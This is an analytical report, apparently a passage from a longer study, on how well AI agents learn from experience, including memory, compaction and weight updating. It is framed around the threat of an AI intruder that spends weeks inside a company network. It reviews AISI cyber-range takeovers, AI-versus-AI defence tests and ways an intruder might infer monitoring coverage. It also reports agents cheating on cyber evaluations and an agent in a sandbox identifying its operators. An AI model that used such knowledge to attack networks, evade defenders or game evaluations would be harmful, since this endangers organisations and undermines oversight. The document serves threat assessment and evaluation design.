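Experience has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. An agent that rises from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a gain of 25%, although its score rose by only a third as much. On the database task, even an ideal learner would fall short of 100%, because a perfect score requires answering every question, including the first, without exploring.

A system can gain a lot from experience and still perform poorly. Another task gives agents a series of biased medical studies to use in estimating survival for 36 groups of patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems on this task, but also the lowest score. Its total score was −0.78 with its notes and about −1.58 without them. The score with experience matters as much as the gain when assessing a threat.

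### Full context, compaction and retrieval

The table shows eight of the 12 systems. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, and the cost is for one run through all six tasks. The gains on the database task are calculated from the paper's totals for that task.

| System | Model | Gain, all six tasks | Gain, database task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 25% | $30.40 |
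| Claude Code (coding agent with compaction) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 44% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 (retrieval) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 36% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 24% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 11% | $31.50 |
| Codex (coding agent with compaction) | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 17% | $27.20 |
| ACE (playbook of lessons) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7% | $62.80 |
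| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 19% | $14.30 |

The paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That's fair for the notepads and for ACE, which cost the most of any system and gained little. It's too strong for the rest, because the intervals of the top two systems overlap almost completely and Mem0 matched the full history on the same model at the same cost.

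The uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest, because the researchers ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it. On the database task, the five systems built on GPT-5.4 scored between 3.5 and 6.0 out of 40 without experience. That range is wider than one might expect from systems using the same model, although they also differ in their instructions and software. Mem0 gained more total points on this task than the full history did, but about a quarter of that lead comes from Mem0's lower starting score.

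Even so, two systems, Mem0 and Claude Code, clearly did better on the database than the same models with their full history. Mem0 may have done better because facts about a database are short and specific, which suits retrieval, while a full history is cluttered with failed queries and, after the migration, outdated facts. Compaction alone can't explain Claude Code's result, since Codex also uses compaction and gained less than the full history did, though the researchers could afford only one run of Codex on this task.

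Sonnet 4.6 often scored zero on a database question when it had no experience, but it mostly avoided these failures when it had its full history. Much of its gain came from avoiding them rather than from answering faster and faster. An agent that knows a network might similarly make fewer serious mistakes without working noticeably faster.

Experience helped most clearly when an agent only had to remember earlier observations. In one task, the agent receives 90 scans of a radio band and must report every transmitter that uses it, including any currently silent. GPT-5.4 scored an average of 0.51 out of 1 with its full history and 0.22 without it. Keeping track of a server that runs only at the end of the month is a similar problem.

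Taking notes can greatly reduce an agent's winnings in poker. In the poker task, the agent plays 120 hands against three kinds of simulated opponent with fixed habits, such as never folding. Sonnet 4.6 won about 340 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) with its full history, about 317 without any memory, and only 115 with a notepad. The opponent changes four times during the task, so a note that was right about the last opponent could lead the agent to play badly against the next one.

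### What happens just after a change

An average over 40 questions hides how an agent does at the moment its knowledge goes out of date. The researchers therefore split the gain into two parts. Stability comes from the first question in each new set of conditions, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. Plasticity comes from the later questions, when it has had some feedback. If B is the share of first questions:

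stability = B × (with − without, on first questions) / (maximum − without, on all questions)

plasticity = (1 − B) × (with − without, on later questions) / (maximum − without, on all questions)

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalised gain. Suppose first questions make up 5% of the total, or two of the 40 database questions, one at the start and one after the migration. Suppose also that the agent relies on outdated facts, so experience lowers its average on these questions from 0.40 to 0.20. On the others, experience raises the average from 0.40 to about 0.568. Stability is then −1.7%, plasticity is 26.7%, and the total is still 25%.

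A system can do badly after every change with little effect on its overall gain. In the database task, a wrong first answer loses at most one point. But an intruder who uses an account that an administrator closed yesterday may alert the defenders and get no further attempts.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability but was slower to take in new information. Claude Code and the agent given its full history adapted fastest within a set of conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Notes seem to preserve older conclusions, while a full history seems to give the agent more of what it has just seen. An agent on a network would need both stability and fast adaptation, and none of these systems was best at both.

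### Wrong beliefs and weak feedback

The agents often formed a wrong belief about the database early and kept it even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. An agent that decided on question three that all prices were in dollars could repeat the mistake on every later question about electronics. MemoryArena's agent also kept its first guess, but it was judging its own evidence rather than ignoring a correction.

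Agents made the opposite mistake too. In the sales task, an agent forecasts demand for a furniture retailer with shops in three cities. After a forecast that scored 0.945, one agent decided it had been too optimistic about New York and predicted flat sales of about 228 king-size bed frames a year. When the next score was 0.936, the agent concluded it had been too pessimistic and predicted growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 bed frames in the fifth year. Each score covered 75 forecasts and the two were almost equal, so they contained very little information about bed frames.

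In the medical task, an agent had evidence from earlier studies about patient groups that the current study didn't cover. It dismissed 28 of the 36 groups as belonging to another study's format and submitted the same estimate for all of them.

The medical task was also the only one of the six where agents got no score between rounds, and it showed the least learning. The missing feedback may not be the main reason, because the studies were biased in different ways and used different names for the same variables. But an intruder's position is closer to this task than to the database task, because an intruder gets no feedback on a guess about the monitoring, at least until the guess proves badly wrong.

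### How far the benchmark reaches

CL-Bench covers much less experience than a long intrusion would. Its tasks contain 12 to 120 items each, and the database task allows at most 600 exploratory queries. The agent in the earlier token budget took 21,000 actions and collected 42 million tokens in three weeks. Keeping the full history in context had the highest gain in CL-Bench, but this agent couldn't do that with so many tokens. It would have to use compaction or retrieval, which gave less consistent results.

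The researchers didn't test any system that updates its weights, and the models they used, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been surpassed. The gain from experience could be larger or smaller with a newer model, which might use its experience better but might also work out the database so quickly on its own that experience adds less.

### Two scores for the same model

On the database task, the software around a model affected scores more than the choice of model. Five models with their full history in context scored between 11.6 and 15.7 out of 40, while Sonnet 4.6's score ranged from 11.0 with a notepad to 22.1 in Claude Code. This software could also affect scores on other tests of learning, including ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that *Continual Learning Bench* describes as measuring how agents acquire skills within an environment.

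Suppose a model scores 60% on such a test with a standard harness used for every developer's models, and 95% with a harness its own developer designed to manage its context. The model could solve nearly all the problems, but would often fail with the standard harness because of how that harness manages context. A low score with a generic harness may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI intruder could learn with a harness improved by its developer or a skilled criminal.

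The 60% score would be fairer for comparing this model with another company's, because the other model would also run without its developer's own features. The gap of 35 percentage points also wouldn't be a gain as CL-Bench defines it. An agent can build up experience within an environment under either harness, so neither score would show how well it performs without that experience. Features that help in a short test may also help less over three weeks of work, when the agent collects far more material and some of it becomes outdated.

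### AISI's simulated company networks

Cyber ranges are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones. In it, an agent starts with access to a small company network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take human experts 20 hours.

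AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in three of ten attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts by May. With only ten attempts, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

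AISI has since built harder ranges. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers planted no route for the agent to find.

| Range | Model | Date of results | Complete solutions |
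|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
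| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for Zero Energy and adds that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five hours in that title is the time of the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

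These runs required some learning about the network. AISI says the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they had learned on different systems, and that it had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. An agent had to connect facts it found hours apart, and the successful runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra could do this reliably for about 15 hours. They don't show how much the agent depended on knowledge of this particular network, since a strong enough general attacker might have found a way in while understanding little about the company.

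A mistake in the setup also let the agents reach internal services from the start, without first breaking into outward-facing machines, though they had no passwords. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.

An experiment outside the ranges better shows what agents can infer from traces. In April 2026 AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An intruder pieces together the same kind of knowledge about a target, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could have kept and used it for weeks.

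### What larger budgets buy

AISI gave agents on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and they kept making progress up to that limit. In a separate study with the security company Irregular, it tested larger budgets on a selection of private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from larger budgets.

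Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of around 5.4 points per doubling. On the same trend, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. AISI notes that tests by the research organisation METR suggest the trend may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

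AISI's agents used compaction to fit this work into their context windows. The finding is therefore some evidence that recent agents can keep making progress after losing the exact text of their history. But a larger budget also lets an agent try more approaches, and the study doesn't separate that effect from learning.

A budget of 100 million tokens also allows less new experience than its size suggests. If the budget counts everything the model rereads, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens with each action and never compacts its context will use it up after about 315 actions. It will have taken in about 630,000 new tokens, which fit in one modern context window. Compaction allows more actions, but the three-week agent in the earlier example processed 10.5 billion tokens, about a hundred times this budget.

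### Ranges with active defenders

In most of these tests, no one is defending the network. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy runs automated protection on its machines but has no security staff or AI system responding to incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results don't provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

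In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI models defend cyber ranges during attacks by an AI. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind one of the defending models, and others work for the company that supplied the more realistic ranges. In the first set of tests, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked and had 60 minutes to capture flags, which are markers that show which machines an attacker has taken over. Either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini, defended the network.

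| Defence | Flags captured on a network of 6 machines | Flags captured on a network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

According to the paper's abstract, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but the second row of the table works out to 60% to 70%. A defender on one machine helped little because the attacker could use a similar machine next to it. A single defender with control of the whole network stopped the attack completely. With Opus 4.6 as the defender, this cost only $1.31 on the larger network.

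Longer exercises on more realistic networks, in which the defender started half an hour before the attacker, gave mixed results. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a simulated technology company, Opus 4.6 as defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its speed and reduced the number of machines taken over by 45%.

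When alias2-mini defended the company instead, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus had, but it didn't change the passwords and locked itself out of its own systems. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defence. Detecting the attacker didn't help much while the attacker's information about the network was still correct.

In these tests, the attacker got an address to start from and had to discover the rest of the network, while the defender had network diagrams, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring. The results therefore show what happens when an agent that knows the network well defends it against one that has just arrived. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues didn't test an attacker with three weeks of accumulated knowledge. Such an attacker might do much better, or the defender might, in its first five minutes, make most of that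 knowledge useless.

On the network of 30 machines, the successful defenders blocked so many connections that every server became unreachable. This counts as a complete success in a test range, where nobody needs the servers, but in a hospital it would be an outage, and staff would demand that the connections be restored. An intruder who knew which connections the staff couldn't work without might rely on those.

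### What the ranges leave out

A test range can include much of what matters for breaking in, such as unfamiliar software, separate parts of the network and passwords left where they shouldn't be. Some real networks are easier targets than Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security, Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help.

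But ranges contain little of the knowledge that took human intruders weeks to collect. Zero Energy has no cloud services, none of the leftovers that build up in an old network, and no real users whose habits an agent could study, such as an administrator's weekly routine or a clerk's way of approving payments. An agent can learn the naming rule in a simulated network, but the designers probably chose the names all at once, so the network may lack the exceptions that make real names misleading.

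The tests also include nothing like a month-end closing, a holiday or an administrator's resignation. Even GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted under two days, and the more realistic exercises with defenders were designed to last 4 to 24 hours. An agent never has to resume work after a week's wait, when some of its notes have gone out of date.

An agent can also score well on a range by using knowledge it didn't get by exploring. In another test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a team of agents captured 19 of 27 flags on a commercial training network, but it had found published solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet switched off, which rules out finding solutions online.

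### The missing measurement

Researchers need a test that combines the comparison in CL-Bench with a simulated organisation that keeps changing. The simulated staff would send messages, close tickets, approve payments and go on holiday. Some of their habits would be undocumented, and some exceptions would happen only once a month. The agent would work there for several weeks of simulated time. Researchers would then score it twice on the same new tasks, once with everything it had accumulated and once after a reset.

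Both versions would need the same passwords and access to machines. After three weeks inside, an intruder usually has wider access as well as more knowledge, so a reset that removed both would make knowledge look more valuable than it is.

A third version could start with an accurate briefing written by the people who designed the organisation. Its score would be a more realistic maximum than perfection, since some tasks will be hard even for an agent that knows everything about the place. If the agent scores 0.30 after a reset, 0.45 with its own notes and 0.70 with the briefing, then:

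(0.45 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.15 / 0.40 = 37.5%

The agent's own learning would have given it a little over a third of the benefit of the full briefing. Measured against a maximum of 1.0 instead, the gain would be about 21%, and readers couldn't tell how much of the shortfall came from poor learning and how much from hard tasks.

Researchers could also test the agent with notes from a different simulated company. If those notes helped nearly as much as the agent's own, the agent had mostly written down general methods. If they helped little or did harm, its own notes contained knowledge specific to the target.

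Halfway through a test, the researchers could move the payroll to a new server and replace an administrator. They should report the first tasks after the change separately, because an average could hide a dangerous mistake. They should also include periods when the agent gets no feedback, since an intruder gets very little.

A test could simulate weeks in less real time. An agent learns the date from the computers it uses, so the simulation could run through a quiet weekend in a second, as long as it slowed down when there was something to observe. A human team could take part only at normal speed, which would make a direct comparison with people much more expensive.

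Researchers could measure most of the relevant learning with harmless tasks, without attack tools. For example, an assistant in the IT department has to learn which server to update, whom to ask and when the finance staff need it. These tasks wouldn't show whether an agent can learn what defenders watch while avoiding their attention. That would need a smaller, separate test in a closed range.

The main obstacle may be the number of runs needed. If agents succeed 30% of the time after a reset and 45% with experience, researchers need about 160 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the $2,400 estimated earlier for reading three weeks of history with caching, 160 experienced agents would cost about $384,000, not including the model's output. Researchers could save money by copying one agent's notes and testing them many times,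 but the result would depend on whether that agent happened to be well placed to see the exceptions. A better way to save money would be to score each agent on many separate tasks, as long as the tasks didn't all depend on the same few facts.

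## Updating the model's weights

All the systems in *Continual Learning Bench* had frozen weights, so their gains came from text in the context window. Training would instead put knowledge such as the hospital's naming rule into the model's weights.

### How experience changes the weights

Training needs examples, so the harness or a person first has to turn experience into pairs of inputs and correct outputs. For the hospital, an input might be a machine's name and the output a description of the machine. The model computes how probable it finds the correct output. The loss L is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the tokens in the examples, so a model that finds the right answer unlikely has a high loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves every weight a small step the other way:

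θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η∇L(θₙ)

Here θₙ is the full set of weights after n steps, and the learning rate η controls the size of each step. A weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.498 if η is 0.001. One step changes billions of weights slightly, and after enough steps the model gives the right description without the example in its context.

The form of the training examples matters a lot. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened after its original training. They generated questions and answers from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. They then asked it direct questions, such as which regions an earthquake had affected, and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

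| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article always in context | 91% | 100% |

Simply training a model on tickets and handbooks would therefore probably teach it little. Fine-tuning, the usual way to train a finished model further on example answers, worked much better once the articles had been turned into questions.

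The untrained model with the right article in its context still scored highest, but its retrieval system always found that article. On direct questions, it scored 0.91 and self-distillation scored 0.89. If a missed article means a wrong answer, retrieval has to find the right one about 98% of the time (0.89 / 0.91) to match self-distillation.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model uses the same weights for many abilities, such as applying the naming rule and doing arithmetic, so a training step that makes one answer more likely also shifts others. The new examples don't penalise damage to other abilities, and this damage can build up until the model loses them.

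In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a small model 1,000 quiz facts, one at a time. They tested it on separate questions, some of which it could answer before the training. Its score on these questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. It fell by 71% with LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains small additions to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

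Learning isolated facts in sequence is a harsh test, because each training step uses only paraphrases of one sentence. A model may forget much less when it trains on broader material. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), fine-tuning a model on several subjects in turn reduced its average score on general tests from 50.4 to 46.2. A loss of that size might be hard to notice in an agent's daily work, though it could grow with further rounds of training.

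IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the usual remedies for forgetting into three types. Replay mixes older examples into the new training, regularisation limits how far important weights can move, and dynamic architectures add capacity for new skills. Lin and colleagues object that replay becomes less practical as experience accumulates, because the model has to rehearse more and more examples.

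### Using the model as its own teacher

Self-distillation, the method that came closest to perfect retrieval in the table, starts from in-context learning. Shenfeld and colleagues run the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the question x and some helpful material c, such as a worked example. The student sees only the question. Training makes the student's answers more like the teacher's, so the student learns to behave as though it had the material in its context:

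L(θ) = average over y of log[p(y | x) / p(y | x, c)]

Here y is an answer that the student writes, p(y | x) is the student's probability for it, and p(y | x, c) is the teacher's. If the student gives an answer a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the logarithm is 1.39, and training makes the student less likely to give that answer. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the logarithm is −1.10, and training makes the student more likely to give it. The researchers derive their method from this formula, but they got the best results with the two distributions swapped.

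The student model trains on its own answers, and the teacher is the same model with more information, so training doesn't change the weights much. In the tests, one model learned three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at each skill once training on the next one began.

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at the task it is learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical questions whose example answers contained no reasoning, its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5% and its answers got shorter. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%. This matters for learning from workplace records because a support ticket usually describes what somebody did but not why.

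Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also depends on the model being good at in-context learning. A model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. Some trained models also began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text.

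The approach isn't always stable. SDPO, a related method introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), learns from feedback on the model's own attempts. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with SDPO forgot more over successive rounds than those trained with an established reinforcement learning method, and sometimes collapsed. They attribute this partly to a loop in which teacher and student amplify each other's quirks. A model teaching itself for weeks without supervision would risk the same problem.

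### Changing only a few weights

Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to prevent forgetting by leaving nearly all the weights untouched. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of their model with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a handful. For each batch of new examples, they gave slot i a score:

score(i) = (share of the batch's reads that go to slot i) × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

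N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number that use the slot. Suppose a slot gets 1% of the reads. If nine of the ordinary batches use it, its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. If all 1,000 use it, its score is zero. The formula gives widely used slots low scores because changing them could damage how the model handles ordinary text. When teaching single facts, the researchers updated only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

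The score on the older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned at least as many new facts. However, the model had only 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers had built the memory layer in from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that are already trained and also reports little forgetting. Neither paper includes a test of the method on a model large enough to run a long intrusion.

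### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning doesn't need correct answers, only a way to score attempts. GRPO, the established method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, has the model try the same task several times and compares the results:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

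GRPO therefore works best when a task is neither too easy nor too hard, and when the model can restart it from the same point. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel calls tasks that can be restarted this way "grindable". A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a piece of software, but they can't all practise the checkout on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would block them. An intruder can't restart from the same point in a company's network either, because the first attempt changes the network and may alert someone.

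### Training on the text at hand

With test-time training, the model updates some of its weights while it reads. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* describes a version that trains on the incoming text by predicting each next token. Earlier training prepares the model to learn well this way. Attention compares each new token with all the previous ones, but this model compresses what it has read into a fixed number of weights, so reading the next token doesn't get slower as the text grows.

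In NVIDIA's tests on models with 3 billion weights, the method was 2.7 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens and 35 times as fast at 2 million. It also predicted text slightly better at 128,000 tokens. But the preparatory training was 3.4 times slower than normal, and predicting text well on average doesn't show that a model can remember one machine's name. NVIDIA compares the method to a brain and retrieval to a notepad, and expects retrieval to remain useful when details matter.

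Google's experimental Hope design updates different parts of the model at different speeds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other in context. A standard model lost much of the first language after learning the second. A version with three levels of updating nearly matched the scores for learning one language alone. An agent that learns one part of a company and then moves to the next faces a similar problem. The Hope experiments tested models only up to about 8 billion weights.

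### Eight methods on the same model

These results come from different models and tests, so the methods are hard to compare. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight of them, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Two changed only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation, SDPO and GRPO trained all the weights. The other two compressed text into small trained components or temporary weight changes.

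The first experiment gave the model 500 examples each of software tool use, finance questions and biology questions, in that order. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. With the two compression methods, the model forgot less than with GEPA but also learned little.

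The second experiment is closer to what happens when an administrator replaces a server. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and trained the model on facts that had changed. They also checked whether it still knew facts that hadn't changed. Each score is the share of answers, from 0 to 1, whose words matched the correct answer closely enough to count as right.

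GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points out of 100 above the untrained model on changed facts without lowering its score on unchanged facts, so the paper rates it best at updating knowledge.

That 1.6-point advantage amounts to less than one fact, because each stage tested only 50 changed facts. Many of the changes were also only formatting edits. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit, self-distillation no longer harmed the model's recall of unchanged facts, but the model still didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

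Self-distillation scored 89% on natural disasters but failed in the July comparison, which used a different teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher the relevant article, whereas the July teacher was the model from the previous stage, which pulled the student back towards what it had already learned. The July comparison also made only one pass through its 500 examples, in about 16 training steps. Its finding that self-distillation is slow to replace outdated facts may therefore apply only to this version of the method.

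In the third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days, a task with very noisy feedback. The model got worse with GRPO, probably because GRPO rewarded guesses that were right by luck. With self-distillation, its accuracy on future years rose from roughly 50% before training to about 62%. However, each year had only 50 test reports, and 31 correct out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 48% to 74%.

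Updating the weights had its clearest success in the last experiment, where agents carried out linked tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Qwen3-8B couldn't complete any chain longer than one step. After fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step ones. A playbook raised a larger model, with 32 billion weights, from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains. However, Qwen3-8B learned a general skill from a stronger agent, which is easier than learning from its own mistakes about the peculiarities of one company.

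When a password changes, an agent that keeps notes has to edit only one line. In the July comparison, none of the methods that trained the weights could replace a fact nearly as reliably.

### Whether learning on the job needs new weights

Patel made the best-known argument for weight updating in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, and found that they did simple tasks moderately well but never got better at them. He argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice.

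Patel's main example is learning the saxophone. A student normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play Charlie Parker from reading them. Patel thinks summaries lose tacit knowledge in the same way. He had seen a coding agent undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary left out the reason for the change.

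The coding example is good evidence that bad summaries cause trouble, but a better note would have fixed the problem. The saxophone example is a stronger case for training, because much of what the player learns can't be put into words. How much that matters for an intruder depends on whether knowing a network is mostly a skill, like playing an instrument, or mostly a set of facts that can be written down, like an address book.

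The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well and adjusting. He thought AI systems were worse at this because they judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each experience, but he expected both problems to diminish. He also thought simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had made this easy to do.

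One argument for using context and notes instead of updating weights is that an agent can remember last week by putting its notes back into its context. People can hold so little in mind at once that they have to change their brains to do the same. If an agent needs half of a million-token window for its current task and adds 10,000 tokens of lasting notes a day, the other half can hold 50 days of notes without the agent shortening them or moving them to disk. When a better model comes out, it can read the same notes, but any training done on the old model has to be repeated.

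A day's work also provides very little training data, though methods that learn more from each example would make this less of a problem.

Dorovatas and colleagues argue for using context and memory for daily work and training the model occasionally, during quiet periods. They think memory alone will either grow without limit or lose important details when the agent compresses it, and that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes. But frequent training causes forgetting. Transformer describes a similar division in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly.

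This design is reasonable, but it is a proposal without experimental results. Its benefits would also take time to appear. An intruder who stays three weeks may leave before the first useful round of training, while one who keeps access for years, as Volt Typhoon did, could complete many rounds.

### Facts and judgements about a network

Considering the four kinds of target knowledge makes the disagreement easier to settle. Each combines facts that someone could write down with judgements that a person forms from many examples.

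| Kind | Facts | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Naming conventions | The rule, the codes and the known exceptions | Almost none |
| Administrators' habits | Working days, responsibilities and planned absences | Whether an action would seem out of character to colleagues |
| Monitoring coverage | Which machines send logs, and to whom | What it means when nobody reacts |
| Business processes | Approval limits, deputies and closing dates | Which payments an experienced clerk would question |

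Naming conventions are better kept in notes than in the model's weights. The whole rule fits in a sentence, and the agent can list the exceptions and correct the list when a server changes its function.

An agent might have to compare forty timestamps to learn a fact it can record in a few words, such as that the administrator works on Thursdays. Training the model on the timestamps might teach it the pattern without anyone asking it to look, which would help with habits that an agent misses when taking notes. But the tests of weight updating described here either taught facts the researchers had already identified or trained models on scored tasks, so they don't show whether a model would pick up such patterns unprompted.

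Business processes are the best case for training. A clerk who has handled thousands of invoices may sense that one looks wrong before being able to say why. A finance system also records many past payments and which ones someone rejected, which could serve as training data. But the agent could instead retrieve similar past payments and compare them in context, and no published test shows whether training would work better.

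Judging whether the defenders' silence means that nobody is watching takes even more experience, but there is almost no data to train a model on, because an intruder rarely finds out what a quiet week meant. Without that answer, there is no correct output to train on and no score for reinforcement learning. A model trained on its own guesses could become more confident in them without becoming more accurate.

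### What training on a network would require

The first requirement is access to the weights. Anyone can download an open model and train it without revealing the training data. With a closed model, only the developer can change the weights. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they receive the customer's data and can check it for misuse or refuse the job. A criminal who wants to train on stolen documents therefore has a strong reason to use an open model, even if the best closed models are more capable.

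Training also requires enough examples. The July comparison used 500 per stage. At 50 support tickets per working day, a company produces that many in two weeks. An administrator who installs updates once a week takes nearly ten years to produce 500 timestamps, and a finance department needs almost 42 years for 500 monthly closings. Rewriting the examples in different words, as Lin and colleagues did, helps a model absorb a known fact but provides no new evidence about whether the fact is true.

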